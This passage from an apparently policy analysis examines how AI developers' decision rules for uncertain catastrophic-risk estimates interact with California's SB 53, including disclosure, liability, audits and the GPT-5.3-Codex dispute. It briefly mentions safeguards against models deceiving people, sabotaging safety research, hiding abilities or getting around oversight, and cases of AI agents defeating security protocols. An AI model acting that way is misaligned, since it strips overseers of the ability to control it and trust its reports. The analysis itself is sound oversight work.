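The lower-end rule excludes even the subway release, which would more likely than not exceed the threshold. With that much uncertainty, the rule would cover the release only if its median were above 200. The cyberattack's interval is proportionally as wide as scenario A's, but its threshold is five times the median instead of two and a half times. Its mean is therefore only about half the threshold, while its upper end is twice the threshold.

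### The pathogen and the theater

The pathogen has the lowest median of the four casualty scenarios and the highest mean. Outcomes with more than 5,000 casualties have only a 0.7% probability but account for about 63% of the mean. If the analysts learned that the pathogen could harm at most 300 people, the mean would fall from 252 to about 44. The mean rule would then no longer cover the risk, but the exceedance probability would still be 21%.

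The analysts understand the theater release best. It would almost certainly harm between 30 and 53 people, yet only the upper-end rule covers it, and by just three casualties. It misses the 10% cut-off because of rounding. The upper end of the interval is 1.325 times the median, while the median is 1.333 times the lower end. An analyst who calculated the spread from the lower end would therefore get an exceedance probability of 10.1% instead of 9.6%, and the 10% cut-off would cover the release. A developer should treat a difference this small as a tie.

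A developer has reason to cover the pathogen attack, which would probably harm about five people, and leave out the theater release, which would almost certainly harm about 40. The statutes exclude a toll of 40 however certain it is, and the pathogen is twice as likely to harm more than 50 people. When the toll exceeds 50, it averages about 1,200 for the pathogen and 54 for the theater release. The median rule ranks the theater release above the pathogen, although it covers neither.

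The order can also change once the developer accounts for how likely each incident is. With the illustrative cut-off of 0.1% a year for an incident above the threshold, the developer would cover the pathogen release if its annual probability were at least about 0.5%, the theater release at about 1%, and the theft at about 90%. If the theater release had an annual probability of 2% and the pathogen release 0.1%, the developer would cover the theater release but not the pathogen release.

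Developers mostly build safeguards around capabilities, so the number of scenarios a rule covers can be misleading. The same chemistry tests and filters apply to all three chemical releases. A developer that uses the median rule already needs them for the subway release, so covering the other two would add little. The median rule's more important omissions are the pathogen and the cyberattack. The mean rule brings in biology, and the 10% cut-off brings in both biology and cybersecurity. The upper-end rule adds only the theater release, which needs no new kind of safeguard.

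### What coverage requires under SB 53

If a large developer covers the cyberattack, the text of SB 53 that AGORA archives requires its framework to describe how it does the following:

- defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose the risk, which may have several tiers;
- applies mitigations based on those assessments;
- reviews whether the mitigations are adequate before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
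- uses third parties to test both the risk and the mitigations;
- manages the risk from its own internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

The developer must then follow what it wrote. When it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. It can put these in a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a new model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders may never learn which internal risks a developer assessed.

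The statute sets no minimum strength for mitigations, so the burden of a false alarm, and therefore the best cut-off, depends largely on what the developer commits to do about covered risks in its framework.

### Misleading statements and an unstated rule

SB 53 bars every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but unreasonable belief isn't enough.

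Suppose a developer uses the median rule without saying so and publishes "We found no catastrophic risk from cyberattacks." Its analysts had estimated a 12.5% chance that the attack on the logistics company would cause more than $1 billion in damage. A reader would probably think the developer had ruled out such a loss, or at least found it very unlikely. The developer could reply that the statute doesn't specify a rule and that the median is a standard summary of an estimate. That reply might well satisfy the exception, but no court appears to have decided a similar case.

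The defense would be weaker for the lower-end rule, because it is hard to reasonably call a risk noncatastrophic when it will probably exceed the threshold. A developer that chose its rule after seeing the estimates would have trouble showing good faith.

Stating the rule removes most of this problem. "The median estimate for this attack is $200 million, and we classify risks by their medians" is accurate, and readers who object to the median can say so. But a rule in the framework is binding, and a developer that materially changes it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that leaves its rule unstated avoids both duties, so SB 53 gives it a reason to do so even though its later statements become riskier.

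The ban also applies only to statements. A developer that screens out the cyberattack early and never mentions it makes no false statement unless it claims that its assessment was complete.

Enforcement is another reason a developer might take the chance. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The maximum is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. A hidden decision rule would be especially hard to find that way, because the only sign of it might be a scenario missing from a list.

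### Whether published frameworks state a rule

Probably none of the major frameworks included a rule for estimates that straddle the threshold when SB 53 took effect. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

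One criterion comes close to a decision rule. It concerns risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and severity of harm. All twelve companies scored below 25% on it. Their thresholds often depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. A company that had published even a simple cut-off, such as a 5% chance of more than 50 casualties, would presumably have scored higher.

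The grading standard is demanding, and it comes partly from the graders. They work at SaferAI, and one of them, Siméon Campos, is the lead author of the risk management proposal from which they took their criteria. They also graded what the frameworks contained, which may differ from what the companies do. Still, they calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Of the four parts they graded, risk analysis and evaluation, which includes risk tolerance, had the lowest figure, 39%, so a company looking for a rule would have found little to borrow from its competitors.

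Several companies have revised their frameworks since then, but OpenAI's May 2026 framework, for one, gives no percentile or confidence level.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) traces the gap to the use of capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk. These thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible and often leave out external factors, such as who might attempt an attack. Older industries state their limits in terms of the harm itself. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. According to the review, how AI developers could meaningfully tie their own criteria to harm is still an unsolved problem.

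Many developers also measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if each company uses its competitors' models as the baseline, total risk can rise steadily while every company reports a small increase. A developer whose model gives the same help as a rival's could then report no added risk from any scenario in the table, whatever its decision rule.

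SB 53 seems to block part of that argument. Its exclusion for publicly available information applies only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", so it doesn't cover help that people can get only from a rival's model. But the statute also requires a model to "materially contribute" to the harm, and a developer could try to use that wording to reintroduce the baseline.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

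OpenAI has already had a public dispute over vague wording in its Preparedness Framework, though the wording concerned safeguards rather than casualties. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that, as a precaution, it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. In such cases the framework calls for extra safeguards to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore violated SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

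OpenAI denied this. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the extra safeguards were meant only for models that combine high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts agreed.

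Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that he didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release and couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy anyway. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

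OpenAI assumed the model was dangerous in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed it was safe in autonomy because tests hadn't shown otherwise. There may be good reasons for this difference, but stating the standard for each capability in the framework would have left much less to dispute. Nolan reported that the case could become the first test of the new law.

A second dispute followed in July. Critics said in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally seemed to meet the framework's highest cybersecurity level, "Critical", which requires safeguards before development can continue. Calvin publicly asked whether OpenAI disputed that reading.

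A casualty threshold could lead to the same kind of argument. If a framework promises safeguards for "risks of more than 50 casualties," a developer that left out the chemical release in the public building could say after the release that it had always meant a median above 50. Critics could answer that a 26% chance of exceeding 50 is plainly a risk of more than 50 casualties. The critics' reading would fit the wording better, but the developer could point out that neither the framework nor the statute contradicts its own reading.

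### A low cut-off for analysis and a higher one for safeguards

A developer could use two cut-offs instead of one, because studying a risk costs little while safeguards may cost a lot. Risks above the lower cut-off would get a full assessment and a place in the framework, and risks above the higher one would also get expensive safeguards. SB 53 permits this, since it allows capability thresholds with several tiers and leaves the choice of mitigations to the developer.

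The cost formula gives both numbers. Suppose unnecessary safeguards cost $1 million and a missed risk costs $4 million, which puts the cut-off for safeguards at 20%. Suppose also that a full assessment costs $40,000. If the developer would otherwise leave a risk out, an assessment can save at most the exceedance probability times $4 million, so it can be worth paying for only if

p > $40,000 / $4,000,000 = 1%

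The developer would then treat the six scenarios as follows:

| Scenario | Chance of exceeding the threshold | Full assessment (above 1%) | Expensive safeguards (above 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Chemical, public building | 26% | Yes | Yes |
| B. Pathogen | 21% | Yes | Yes, barely |
| C. Chemical, theater | 9.6% | Yes | No |
| D. Chemical, subway station | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| E. Cyberattack | 12.5% | Yes | No |
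| F. Theft | 0.1% | No | No |

Perfect information would be worth up to $500,000 for the cyberattack and about $4,400 for the theft, which is much less than the assessment costs. A real assessment can't predict the toll perfectly, so the lower cut-off should be somewhat higher than 1%. Both cut-offs apply to conditional probabilities, so they suit only scenarios that are about equally likely.

OpenAI's cybersecurity tests work somewhat like the first stage. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three "canary thresholds", one each for finding exploits, automating a whole attack, and doing so consistently. If a model passes all three, OpenAI can no longer rule out that it is highly capable. Passing doesn't show that it is, because the tests are easier than attacks on well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, and OpenAI applied the full safeguards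 without waiting for a second stage to confirm the result.

Requiring a model to pass every test makes sense if an attacker needs all three skills, as OpenAI found in its review of severe past incidents. But it is risky as a first stage, because each test is another chance to miss a dangerous model. If each test had an independent 10% chance of failing a model that had the skill, a model with all three skills would pass every test only 73% of the time. OpenAI reduces that risk by having an internal safety group review the results along with other evidence.

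Small differences can matter in this kind of screening too. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. On the benchmark OpenAI uses for consistency, the two models scored 87% and 90%, a gap of about one challenge out of 34.

Two cut-offs won't end disputes over classification. A developer that wants to avoid expensive safeguards would still have reason to steer the estimate to just below 20%. It could also leave a risk under assessment indefinitely, so the framework would need a deadline after which an unresolved risk moves to the higher tier.

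The larger danger is that a developer treats only the higher cut-off as the statutory definition. It could then say the cyberattack isn't a catastrophic risk and leave its assessment out of the published summaries, which defeats the purpose of the lower tier. The framework should state that every risk above the lower cut-off counts as catastrophic under SB 53, and that the higher cut-off determines only how strong the safeguards must be.

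### What an auditor should find on record

The published summaries need only cover the assessments a developer made under its framework, so an auditor learns most from the risks that it left out. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a risk register, the list of risks that a company has identified, record its scope and assumptions, the methods used to identify risks, and each change over time. For straddling estimates, an auditor would need more detail:

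- the exact decision rule and cut-off, who approved them, and the date, which should be earlier than the first estimate;
- where each scenario begins (with an attempt or with a successful attack), the period it covers, and whether its figures are conditional on the incident;
- the median, mean, both ends of the interval and the exceedance probability, for casualties, for property damage, and for exceeding at least one of the two thresholds;
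- the type of curve, any assumed correlations, and each expert's answers before the analysts combined them;
- every scenario that the developer considered and left out, with the number that led to the decision;
- any case in which managers overruled the result, with their reasons.

The entry for the theater release might give an exceedance probability of 9.6%, a cut-off of 10%, and the 10.1% probability that results if the analysts calculate the spread from the lower end. An auditor could then quickly see that the decision was close. If the entry contained only "below threshold," the auditor would have to redo the analysis to find that out.

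SB 53 doesn't require most of this. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the statute has no similar rule for the simulations and expert answers behind an assessment. A developer that wants to rely on the good-faith exception still has a reason to keep them, because records from the time are the best evidence that a statement was reasonable when made.

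### Who could set a rule

For now, each developer sets its own rule. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53. The state could encourage developers to publish a decision rule, but its agencies have little power to require one.

The Department of Technology's annual review unfortunately omits the definition of catastrophic risk. The department has to favor definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify, which are good criteria for a decision rule. The Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations that accept federal incident reporting in place of the state's, but this power doesn't extend to the definition. The office also runs the channel through which developers submit their internal-use summaries, and it could perhaps add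 a field for the exceedance probability to the form, though a developer might argue that it doesn't have to fill it in. A court could interpret "material risk" if the Attorney General brought a case, but only after a developer had made its choice.

Outside verifiers could also check which decision rule a developer used and whether it applied the rule consistently. SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, creates state-approved organizations that can assess AI models for safety. Using one is voluntary, and the state's criteria for approving them are due by May 1, 2027 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Those criteria could require verifiers to check developers' use of decision rules. A second law, AB 1405, sets up a mandatory registry of AI auditors from 2029 but doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

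California may soon go further. Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cited cases in which AI agents had worked to defeat companies' security protocols. The recommendations that followed came out on November 18 and are summarized in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). They propose that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards, and that independent testers check models during training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

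None of the recommendations listed in the announcement addresses how to define catastrophic risk or treat uncertain estimates. Still, state-written standards would be the natural place for a decision rule, and the proposals make such a rule more important. If the same definition could lead to a published summary in one case and a shutdown in another, a false alarm would do far more harm in the second case, and no single cut-off would suit both. The state would need something like the two-stage design, with a higher standard of proof for a shutdown.

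Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless they pass as urgent measures with a two-thirds vote. A rule enacted as a non-urgent measure in 2027 would therefore apply from January 2028. New York's new AI office could use its rulemaking power sooner.
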